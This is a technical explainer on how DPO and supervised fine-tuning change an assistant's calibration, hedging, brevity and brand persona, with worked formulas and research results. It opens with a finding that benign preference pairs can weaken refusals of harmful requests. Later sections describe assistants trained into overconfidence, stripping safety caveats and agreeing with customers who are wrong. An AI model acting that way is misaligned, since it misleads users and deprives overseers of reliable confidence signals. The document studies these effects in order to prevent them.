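There is more reason to expect a difference when the pairs show only compliance, because DPO makes the rejected refusals less likely, and refusals of harmless and harmful requests use much the same words. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found that training on a small set of pairs that prefer an answer to a needless refusal also weakened refusals of harmful requests, and did so more than the harmless SFT methods they compared it with.

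## Confidence and calibration after DPO and after supervised tuning

A deployer's training can change a model's confidence in its answers without changing the answers themselves. For example, a bank's assistant might quote the same wrong fee with 60% confidence before training and 99% after. If the bank has employees check only low-confidence answers, they would no longer catch the error after training.

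### Three kinds of confidence

The probability a model assigns to its answer, the confidence it reports when asked, and the doubt it expresses in its wording can differ from one another. A model might assign a probability of 55% to Canberra as the capital of Australia, give 90% as its confidence when asked, and write "The capital is Canberra" without a hedge.

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, works for the first two. Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It is 95% confident in 100 of them and gets 80 right, and 60% confident in the other 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and each bin contains half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. Now suppose that after training the model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 170 right. All the answers fall into one bin with a gap of 0.05. The ECE has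 halved, but the model's confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers therefore often report a second measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the AUROC drops from 0.64 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

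### What each loss does to a probability

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, give a theoretical reason to expect better calibration from SFT than from DPO. Apart from a constant, the SFT loss equals the KL divergence between the distribution of answers in the data and the model's own distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[P_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big] + \text{constant}$$

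The supervised tuning loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the probability with which it occurs in the data. If the data contain correct answers to representative questions, this is also the probability that the answer is right. DPO instead fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another, and its loss depends only on how far the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has moved from that ratio in the reference model.

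A simple case shows how much this matters. Take a large group of yes/no questions that a model can't tell apart, where "yes" is correct 70% of the time, and let $p$ be the probability the model gives to "yes". The average SFT loss is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. For DPO, each question supplies one pair with the correct answer preferred. If $m$ is the margin in favour of "yes", the average loss is $-0.7\log\sigma(m) - 0.3\log\sigma(-m)$, which is lowest at $\sigma(m) = 0.7$. The margin is β times the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of "yes" have grown, so training that runs to the minimum ends at

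$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table gives the resulting probability of "yes" for two starting models.

| Method | Starting model gives "yes" 50% | Starting model gives "yes" 70% |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70% | 70% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 70% | 84% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.99% |

DPO adds the evidence from the preference pairs to what the reference model had already learned, so a model that was correctly 70% sure becomes too sure even with β = 1. A small β increases this overconfidence because it lets the model move further from the reference. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem as preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred answer by a wider margin than people do. They suggest that it spreads to questions outside the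 training data, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong. Ren and Sutherland found that DPO also makes the most likely tokens even more likely, a squeezing effect that would add to the overconfidence.

A real run may stop long before these end points. A model that starts at 50% passes through 70% on its way up, so DPO could improve its calibration at first and then ruin it if training continued.

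A real data set usually contains each question once, with one answer, and the SFT loss on that question is lowest when the answer has a probability of 100%. So SFT keeps a model calibrated only if the model learns patterns shared by many questions and doesn't memorize individual ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked models through ten passes of SFT and found that calibration could change a lot between passes, with the calibration score dropping by as much as 0.29 in a single pass. The number of training examples, which ranged from 100 to 2,000, also made a significant difference.

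The data must also show the model which answers are right and wrong. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) used SFT to train models on only the final decision, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. This reduced ECE to about 7% on common-sense questions and 4% on a content-moderation task, and the improvement carried over to data unlike the training set. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, barely improved calibration.

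A deployer that runs SFT on friendly answers about delivery times isn't training the model on decisions like these. The model learns how often the shop's staff write "We sure do!", which is a poor guide to how often its own answers are correct. *BaseCal* (2026) cites earlier work that found overconfidence both after RLHF and after instruction tuning, which is ordinary SFT on sample answers.

### One assistant trained three ways

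Xie and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an assistant with 4 billion weights. They trained it separately with SFT, GRPO and DPO, for 1,600 steps each. The DPO pairs used the SFT answers as the preferred answers, so this is one of the few direct comparisons of the two methods on equivalent data.

The tasks were yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), sorting news articles by topic (AG News), choosing the best ending for a passage (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K), and trivia with and without supporting documents (TriviaQA). For the first four, confidence was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options. For mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They also included this self-check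 in the training data.

| ECE by task | Before | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.196 | 0.014 | 0.189 | 0.172 |
| AG News | 0.132 | 0.022 | 0.108 | 0.101 |
| HellaSwag | 0.182 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| GSM8K | 0.069 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| TriviaQA | 0.255 | 0.050 | 0.191 | 0.172 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 0.158 | 0.066 | 0.150 | 0.123 |
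| **Average ECE** | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| **Average AUROC** | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| **Average accuracy** | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |

SFT gave by far the best calibration on every task. For example, in each model's least confident tenth of BoolQ answers, the SFT and DPO models both got 58.1% right, but average confidence was 61% for the SFT model and 97% for the DPO model.

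Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Their figures only partly support this for DPO, because its ECE was lower than the original model's on all seven tasks. They attribute the drop to better accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is stuck near 100%. That explanation fits the four tasks with fixed options, where accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, but not TriviaQA without documents, where accuracy dropped by about a point and ECE still fell from 0.255 to 0.172. The model's confidence must have changed for the better there, probably because the training included the self-check.

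The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm, but almost all of it comes from one of the seven tasks, GSM8K, where AUROC went from 0.773 to 0.629. The DPO model got only about 6% of the GSM8K problems wrong, so that figure depends on few errors. In the DPO training data, the rejected answer for each mathematics problem was an empty string, which can't teach a model to tell a sound solution from a faulty one.

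Qwen3-4B-Instruct was a poor choice for testing whether DPO causes overconfidence, because it was already overconfident. Its original training had ended with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that SFT corrected an existing problem and DPO mostly didn't. A better test would start from a well-calibrated assistant like GLM-4 9B, which Xie and colleagues measured but didn't train. Its ECE was 0.016 on HellaSwag and 0.025 on CommonsenseQA, so any damage to its calibration from DPO would be obvious.

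The training settings also differed. DPO used half the learning rate of SFT and half as many prompts, because each batch of 32 answers contained only 16 pairs. It also used a β of 0.05, which the formula above suggests would lead to extreme confidence in a long training run. A higher β might have given a different result.

SFT also had an advantage because, for mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues trained on correct answers that the model had written itself. When they used the solutions supplied with GSM8K instead, accuracy on that task fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. A deployer whose preferred answers come from its staff or another model might see a similar drop.

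In one test, the model looked up documents only when its confidence was below a chosen threshold, and calibration made that threshold a useful control. The original assistant looked up 25% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and about 31% at 0.9, because most of its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the SFT model, the share ranged from under 2% to over 80%. A deployer that hands uncertain questions to human staff would need the same kind of control over how many it hands off.

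### Models that had already been through DPO

Xiao and colleagues tested three open assistants, whose training had ended with DPO, on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, medicine and science. They then used SFT on 3,000 similar questions to train the models to give the letter of the correct option.

| Model | ECE after DPO | ECE after further SFT | Accuracy after DPO | Accuracy after further SFT |
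|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

ECE also fell on science questions that the models hadn't trained on, from 0.132 to 0.022 for Olmo. The extra training had little effect on how they did in general comparisons of helpfulness. So the models' overconfidence was reversible, at least on multiple-choice questions.

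These models aren't a representative sample of assistants trained with DPO. Xiao and colleagues picked them partly because they were badly calibrated, and excluded Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent. The figures show that a model can be seriously overconfident after DPO, but not how often that happens or how much of the error existed before DPO.

The same experiments support the warning that too much SFT can harm calibration. In a second version, Xiao and colleagues trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the answers. Accuracy rose to 83–85%, but ECE was between 0.09 and 0.10 despite an added penalty for poor calibration. Without the penalty, accuracy was high but calibration was poor. They explain this with a theoretical accuracy limit. A model can in principle be perfectly calibrated below that limit, but any higher accuracy must come with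 some calibration error.

In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) report a comparison that suggests the opposite. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights on tasks including mathematics, factual questions, summaries and dialogue. The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better for both measures.

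| Measure | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.112 | 0.101 |
| Brier score | 0.211 | 0.198 |

DPO is slightly better calibrated than SFT here, but this is weak evidence for a deployer. The confidence values come from a separate verifier and a judge model, so they don't measure the probabilities that the overconfidence argument is about. All the methods started from a shared SFT model, so this compares two stages of training more than it compares methods on equivalent data. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose from 52.3% to 58.7%, which could lower ECE without any change in confidence. The paper gives 0.101 both as DPO's average across tasks and as its ECE on GSM8K alone, so it is unclear what the number covers.

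Abas and colleagues were also promoting a competing method that gives less weight to uncertain pairs, and they report an ECE of 0.087 for it. This gave them a reason to make DPO look bad, but not to make it look better than SFT.

Their most useful result for deployers is that mislabelled pairs worsen DPO's calibration. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% of the pairs, DPO's ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.101 to 0.118, and with 30% swapped it reached 0.162. Careless labelling could therefore harm calibration more than the choice between SFT and DPO did in this study.

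### Confidence stated as a number

Much of the concern about stated confidence goes back to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), in which Leng, Huang and colleagues asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while their SFT predecessors gave a wider range of ratings.

Leng and colleagues traced this to the reward models used in RLHF. They added random confidence ratings to existing answers and checked which versions the reward models scored higher. The models consistently gave higher scores to answers with high confidence ratings, even when the answers were otherwise identical or were bad. A model trained with DPO showed the same bias when they used its probabilities to score answers. Human raters who dislike hedged wording could introduce a similar bias into a deployer's preference pairs.

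A model's confidence ratings can rise without worsening its calibration if its accuracy rises too. Leng and colleagues compared a Mistral-7B model before and after DPO on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in six of the twelve comparisons and fell in the other six, by at most about 0.04 in either direction. The model was already badly overconfident after SFT, and plain DPO made little difference to the calibration of its stated confidence.

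They also proposed a modified loss, calibrated DPO (CDPO), which adds two comparisons to the usual one. Write $r(y) = \beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y)$ for the reward that DPO implies, and let $h$ and $l$ stand for a high and a low confidence rating added to an answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,h)-r(y_w,l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(y_l,l)-r(y_l,h)\big)\Big]$$

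The first new term trains the model to give good answers high ratings, the second trains it to give bad answers low ratings, and $w$ sets the weight of both terms. Leng and colleagues applied this loss to the Mistral model already trained with DPO. As a control, they gave the same model further plain DPO training on the same answers. The table shows ECE without step-by-step reasoning.

| Questions | SFT | DPO | More plain DPO | CDPO |
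|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.163 | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.051 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.331 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.104 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.413 | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.257 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.097 |

CDPO helped most on the first three sets and did slightly worse than the original DPO model on SciQ, despite the paper's claim of lower ECE on all six sets. The control, which was more plain DPO, also reduced ECE on all four sets, so the choice of pairs affected calibration even when no pair mentioned confidence. These are small models from 2024, and the result is best read as an early demonstration that DPO can teach calibrated ratings if the pairs reward them.

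### Pairs that reward accuracy or justified confidence

Preference pairs can also rank answers by how truthful they are. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes two ways to do this without human labels. Both break long answers into separate claims, estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and mark the answer with the higher average as preferred. The first method checks the claims against reference texts, and the second uses the model's own probabilities.

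Suppose a model writes two short biographies of the same person. The four claims in the first have estimated truthfulness scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. Those in the second score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.60, so the first is preferred. DPO then makes the model less likely to write the doubtful claims. The second method works only if the model's probabilities are reasonably calibrated, so a deployer would be wise to check them first, especially in an assistant that has already been through DPO. A more recent example, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), applies DPO to pairs of summaries to make the model's summaries more faithful to the facts.

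Training for truthful content doesn't necessarily teach a model to express doubt. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, built pairs for that purpose. They had Mistral-7B write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and gave the answers to a second model that played the listener. The listener had to accept or reject each answer according to how confident it sounded. To stop it from relying on its own knowledge, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues removed the answer itself from the text. They then ranked the replies by whether the listener's decision was right. For the question about Australia's capital, the ranking would look like this:

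| Invented reply | Correct? | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's Canberra, which was purpose-built as the capital. | Yes | Accepts | Best |
| Possibly Sydney, but I'm really not sure. | No | Rejects | Best |
| It might be Canberra, but I'm guessing. | Yes | Rejects | Middle |
| It's Sydney, without a doubt. | No | Accepts | Worst |

The order penalizes an overconfident error more than needless doubt about a correct answer. It also ranks "I think it's London" above a flat statement that the capital of France is London. A model might learn the opposite from Microsoft's sample pair, in which "I think it's London" is the rejected answer.

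Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on about 14,000 such pairs, for at most 250 steps. Measured from the listener's decisions, AUROC rose by an average of 20.7 points and calibration error fell by 7.8 points. People who were then shown answers to 100 trivia questions accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, without rejecting significantly more right ones. The trained models hedged more when uncertain and more often admitted that they didn't know. They also scored 28 points higher for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, which they hadn't been trained on.

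The comparison was with the untrained model and a version trained only to prefer correct answers, so it doesn't show whether SFT on the preferred replies would have worked as well. SFT may do worse on this task because training on "Possibly Sydney, but I'm really not sure" makes the model more likely to name Sydney as well as to hedge. When DPO compares that reply with "It's Sydney, without a doubt", both contain the wrong city, so the upward and downward pushes on the name partly cancel, and the model learns more from the difference in wording.

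## Pairs that prefer short or assured answers

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built pairs that rewarded hedging when the model was likely to be wrong. A deployer that wants crisper replies usually does the opposite, training on pairs in which the shorter or more confident reply is preferred. These pairs are meant to change only the form of an answer, but they can also change its content, because a model that learns to leave out padding may also leave out caveats and warnings.

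The two invented pairs below come from a campsite's chat assistant.

| What the preferred reply omits | Prompt | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed caveat | Is the tap water safe to drink? | Yes. | Yes, but boil it first after heavy rain. |
| Only padding | When does the shop close? | At six. | Great question! The shop closes at six. Is there anything else I can help you with? |

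Both replies about the water begin with "Yes", so the probability of that word cancels out of the DPO loss. The pair therefore teaches the model what to write after "Yes", but nothing about whether the water is safe. DPO makes the full stop more likely, and makes the comma and the words of the warning less likely. SFT on the preferred reply also makes the full stop more likely, and it lowers each alternative's score in proportion to its current probability. If the assistant used to add the warning nine times out of ten, SFT lowers the comma's score sharply, so both methods teach the model to stop before the caveat. SFT doesn't directly train against the words of the warning, but it makes "Yes" more likely as an opening, which could spread to questions where the right answer is no.

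Either method gives the deployer what it wanted from the pair about the shop. DPO directly lowers the probability of the greeting and the closing offer, while SFT lowers it indirectly by making the bare answer more likely.

A model trained on both pairs can't learn from them to distinguish a caveat from padding, because the rule "end the reply sooner" fits both. If the deployer reversed the labels on the water pair, that rule would no longer fit both pairs. Karaman and colleagues did something similar for refusals when they included harmful requests alongside harmless ones.

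### How length enters the DPO loss

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the log ratio in the DPO loss is also a sum:

$$\Delta_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 10 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Raising the probability of every token in the preferred answer by 1% widens the gap between the two log ratios by about 0.1, while lowering the probability of every token in the rejected answer by 1% widens it by about 1. In a brevity pair, making the long answer less likely is therefore the easiest way to reduce the loss. SFT has no loss term that lowers the probability of a rejected answer.

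The CHES score is computed from sums over tokens, so a long rejected answer also tends to raise the score and the risk of likelihood displacement.

Early research on length in DPO dealt with the opposite problem, answers that grew too long. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on human preferences about dialogue and summaries. The preferred answers were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones for dialogue and 8% longer for summaries, but DPO produced answers twice as long on average. Answers grew longer as β got smaller.

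Park and colleagues then looked at the reward that DPO implies, $\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y)$. This reward had little or no connection with length among the answers in the data, but length accounted for 30–46% of its variation among the answers the trained models wrote. DPO had extrapolated a slight tendency far beyond anything in the data. Pairs that prefer short answers might have a similar effect in the other direction and produce replies shorter than any the deployer approved, but this experiment didn't test that.

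Their remedy adds a length term to the margin:

$$m = \beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)$$

The term gives more weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and the answers of 10 and 100 tokens, $m$ starts at −0.9, so the pair's weight $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.71 instead of 0.50. At equal answer lengths, the corrected models won up to 20% more often than plain DPO models in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The correction helps a deployer whose model rambles after training on general preferences. If all the pairs already favour short answers, it only pushes the model harder toward short answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper that also argues the DPO loss is sensitive to length, reports answers 10–40% shorter with its own correction.

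SimPO, the method that Shenfeld and colleagues used in place of DPO, divides each log-probability by the answer's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

*RainbowPO* (2024) notes that SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a constant $\gamma$, the margin by which the preferred answer should win. In the example with 10 and 100 tokens, changing every token's probability by 1% now has the same effect on the loss in either answer. Each token of the long rejected answer, including those in any caveat, is therefore pushed only one tenth as strongly as each token of the short preferred answer.

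When *SimPO* (2024) removed this division in an experiment, the resulting model gave the rejected answer a higher per-token probability in pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. This is probably because a short answer starts with a higher total probability, so the loss gives the pair little weight, as if the model had mostly learned it. DPO doesn't have this problem at the start of training, because the reference model cancels any initial advantage.

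### Raters who mark down doubt

A deployer can also penalize hedging without intending to, if the people or models that label its pairs dislike it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this dislike in four public preference datasets. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with such expressions 9% less often than plain texts. Phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters didn't favor emphatic certainty either. The hedges may not have caused the rejections, because people also hedge more when their answers are poor.

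Zhou and colleagues avoided that problem in a test of a reward model trained on these collections. They gave it questions about capital cities with replies that stopped before the answer, such as "I think it's", so that correctness could not affect the score. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86.

They also showed such openings to 25 people, who chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt. Cutting "I think" from a reply therefore leads most people to accept an answer they would otherwise check.

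In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in newer models. They tested the reward model from the 2024 study and four much stronger ones, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and comparing the scores. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

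Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates hedged from plain answers. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. A deployer can do this with an open reward model but not with a commercial judge available only through an interface.

Language models that act as judges also mark answers down for expressing doubt. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), judges had a reference answer and only had to say whether another answer was correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form and 47.8% when they contained expressions of doubt. For the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the figures were 94.8% and 91.8%. Human judges weren't swayed by the hedges. This is consistent with the bias in the preference data, because those raters were choosing the better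 text, not just checking a fact. It suggests that clear instructions to human raters could help.

AI labellers can also favour wordy or vague answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one trait at a time and compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with those of people. The models chose the wordier version about 60% of the time. They also favoured vague answers, which make many general claims and few specific ones, more than people did. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in over half of the vagueness comparisons. Labels from such models could penalize an honest "I'm not sure" and reward a reply too general to be wrong.

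The preference for long answers depends on which model labels the pairs. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove their bias toward long answers, had overcorrected. On school mathematics problems, these models were more likely to choose a wrong answer over a correct one when the correct one was wordy. A deployer that uses such a model to label brevity pairs could train its own model on short, wrong answers.

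DPO can magnify even a slight bias in the labels, just as it exaggerated confidence in the yes/no example. Suppose every pair contains a hedged and a plain reply of equal quality, raters choose the plain one 54.5% of the time, and the assistant starts out hedging half of its replies. Training to the minimum of the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of a plain reply by $(0.545/0.455)^{10}$, or about 6, so the model ends up hedging about 14% of the time. After SFT on the preferred replies, it would hedge 45.5% of the time, matching the raters' choices. The difference disappears if the plain reply wins every pair, as it would when a deployer trains for assurance on purpose, because both losses are lowest when the model never hedges.

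*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO increased the rate of false statements in several models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. It attributes this increase to preferences that reward fluent, confident replies whether or not they are true. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of confident wording from the effects of the other things those preferences reward.

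### Abstention after brevity training

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test of brevity training. It compares ways of shortening the working that reasoning models write out before they answer. For DPO, the researchers kept pairs from UltraFeedback and another public collection in which the preferred answer was both shorter and better. They trained three models on these pairs for one pass, using LoRA and a β of 0.1.

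They then gave the models 400 harmful prompts and questions whose accompanying text didn't contain the answer. A model succeeds on the second test by saying it can't answer. The table shows each score before and after the change. The L1 method uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons.

| Model and method | Safe replies to harmful prompts (%) | Unanswerable questions recognized (%) | Average tokens on unanswerable questions |
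|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DPO | 30.5 → 34.8 | 60.2 → 63.4 | 373 → 231 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 68.8 → 65.0 | 75.8 → 75.0 | 523 → 452 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, DPO | 71.5 → 82.2 | 68.4 → 75.2 | 398 → 546 |
| Qwen3-8B, L1 | 68.8 → 58.8 | 75.8 → 79.0 | 523 → 373 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 | 21.5 → 20.3 | 51.0 → 34.6 | 1,125 → 395 |

DPO left abstention almost unchanged in one model and improved it in the other two. The improvement in the last of the three models is weak evidence about brevity, because its replies to the unanswerable questions became longer. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is better evidence, since it recognized slightly more of these questions as unanswerable while writing 38% less text. On harmful prompts, only Qwen3-8B got worse after DPO, giving 15 more unsafe replies out of 400. That is far smaller than the 32-point drop in refusals that Lu and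 colleagues measured in their small model after training on UltraFeedback.

Shortening responses with L1 can do harm. The smallest model recognized a third fewer unanswerable questions after L1, while Qwen3-8B improved on that test but gave many more unsafe replies. The harm therefore depends on the model and the method as well as on length. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, found no consensus on how response length affects safety.

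For a deployer, the main limitation of the DPO result is how the pairs were chosen. Zeng and colleagues excluded pairs whose shorter answer was worse, which should have removed many cases like the campsite's tap water. They note that their experiment can't separate the effect of this selection from that of DPO. A deployer that marks every shorter answer as preferred could get a different result. The test also covers only whether a model detects that a passage doesn't contain the answer. A model that does this can still state a doubtful fact from memory without a hedge.

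### Short answers by instruction

Studies that ask for brevity in the prompt show how a short format can affect answers even when the weights don't change. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish with questions based on false or satirical stories. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A good reply has to reject the premise, which takes more words than naming a country.

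The models received either a neutral instruction or one such as "Answer the question briefly". The brief version significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim. The experiment tested prompting rather than training, so it doesn't show the effect of training on pairs that prefer short answers. But a deployer that trains a model to answer in a few words is asking for the same format in every conversation.

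Zeng and colleagues also tried adding "Be concise." to Qwen3-8B's instructions, which lowered the share of unanswerable questions it recognized from 75.8% to 73.4% and the share of safe replies from 68.8% to 63.0%. Both declines were larger than after DPO, so using a prompt instead of training doesn't necessarily prevent the loss.

A deployer that tries to restore lost caveats with a blanket instruction to hedge could lose useful information. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), telling a Llama and a Qwen model to use words such as "may" and "might" made their answers about 26% less comprehensive, although the instruction set no limit on length. This result also comes from prompting, not preference training.

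### DPO and SFT on the same short answers

No study appears to have compared the hedging, abstention or factual accuracy of an assistant trained with DPO on brevity pairs with that of one trained with SFT on the preferred answers from those pairs. The two closest comparisons were made for other purposes and had opposite results.

*Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) compares SFT and DPO as ways to improve factual accuracy. SFT on reference answers raised the score on the factual test but caused sharp declines on other tasks. The paper attributes the declines to the style of the reference answers, which were concise and very different from the model's own. DPO improved the model more than SFT did, even with less training data. The SFT result suggests that a deployer that runs SFT on terse replies written by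 its staff could see similar declines, though the DPO pairs ranked answers by truth, not length.

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) compares training methods on filling gaps in computer code, where a good completion is short and stops at the right place. SFT on the preferred completions worked about as well as the hybrid method ORPO, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. According to the paper, DPO can favour any completion that differs from the rejected one, including one that runs past the end of the gap. SFT directly trains the model on where to stop. Code completions contain no caveats, so the experiment doesn't test honesty, but it shows that DPO can fail to teach a model to be brief even when the preferred answers are short.

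## Pairs that teach a brand voice or persona

Friendly replies often agree with the customer more than plain ones do, so a deployer that picks replies for a brand's tone may also be picking the ones that tell customers what they want to hear. Training on pairs that favour short answers can cause a similar problem by removing caveats along with padding.

### Voice, identity and values

An assistant's voice consists of surface features such as its tone, vocabulary and the name it uses. An outdoor shop can name its assistant Scout and have it say "Howdy" without changing the assistant's identity or values, such as its readiness to correct a customer who is wrong.

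Developers often train voice and values together and call it character training. The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) defines this as post-training that builds a stable persona into the weights. It adds that the subject was largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

### A cheerful yes and a plain no

Suppose a customer asks Scout, "I'm wearing my canvas trainers for the ridge walk in January. They'll be fine, right?" The first two replies below form an invented preference pair. The third is a better choice for the preferred reply.

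| Role in the data | Reply |
|---|---|
| Preferred | You bet! Those trainers will see you right to the top. Have a blast! |
| Rejected | No. Canvas soaks through, and the soles won't grip on ice. You need winter boots. |
| Corrected preferred reply | Ooh, not those! Canvas soaks through, and the soles won't grip on ice. Grab some winter boots and have a blast! |

The person who labelled this pair wanted a cheerful tone, but the two replies also differ in how candid they are and how much they agree with the customer. If the customer had asked how to return worn boots as new, preferring a cheerful yes to a plain no would also have rewarded compliance over refusal.

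A simplified model shows how much of the training can go into agreement. Suppose the assistant decides separately whether to sound cheerful and whether to agree, and training adjusts only these two tendencies. At first, 10% of its replies are cheerful and 20% agree with a customer who is wrong. Write $s_{\text{voice}}$ and $s_{\text{agree}}$ for how far training has raised the log-odds of each tendency, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The DPO margin for the original pair is then

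$$m = \beta\,\big(s_{\text{voice}} + s_{\text{agree}}\big)$$

Both terms lower the loss equally, so each DPO step raises them by the same amount. When both reach 3, the odds of cheerfulness and of agreement have each grown about twentyfold. SFT on the preferred reply instead raises each log-odds in proportion to the gap between its current probability and 1, which starts at 0.9 for cheerfulness and 0.8 for agreement. The table compares the methods when 69% of replies are cheerful.

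| Training | Cheerful replies | Replies that agree with a wrong customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| DPO, original pair | 69% | 83% |
| SFT, original preferred reply | 69% | 74% |
| DPO, corrected pair | 69% | 20% |
| SFT, corrected preferred reply | 69% | 11% |

With the original pair, both methods make the assistant much more likely to approve of canvas trainers on ice, DPO somewhat more so. In the corrected pair, both replies disagree with the customer, so disagreement cancels out of the DPO loss and stays as common as before. SFT, by contrast, makes everything in the corrected reply more likely, including the disagreement. A real model has no separate controls for voice and agreement, so even the corrected pair could change both, but the original pair would be flawed with either method.

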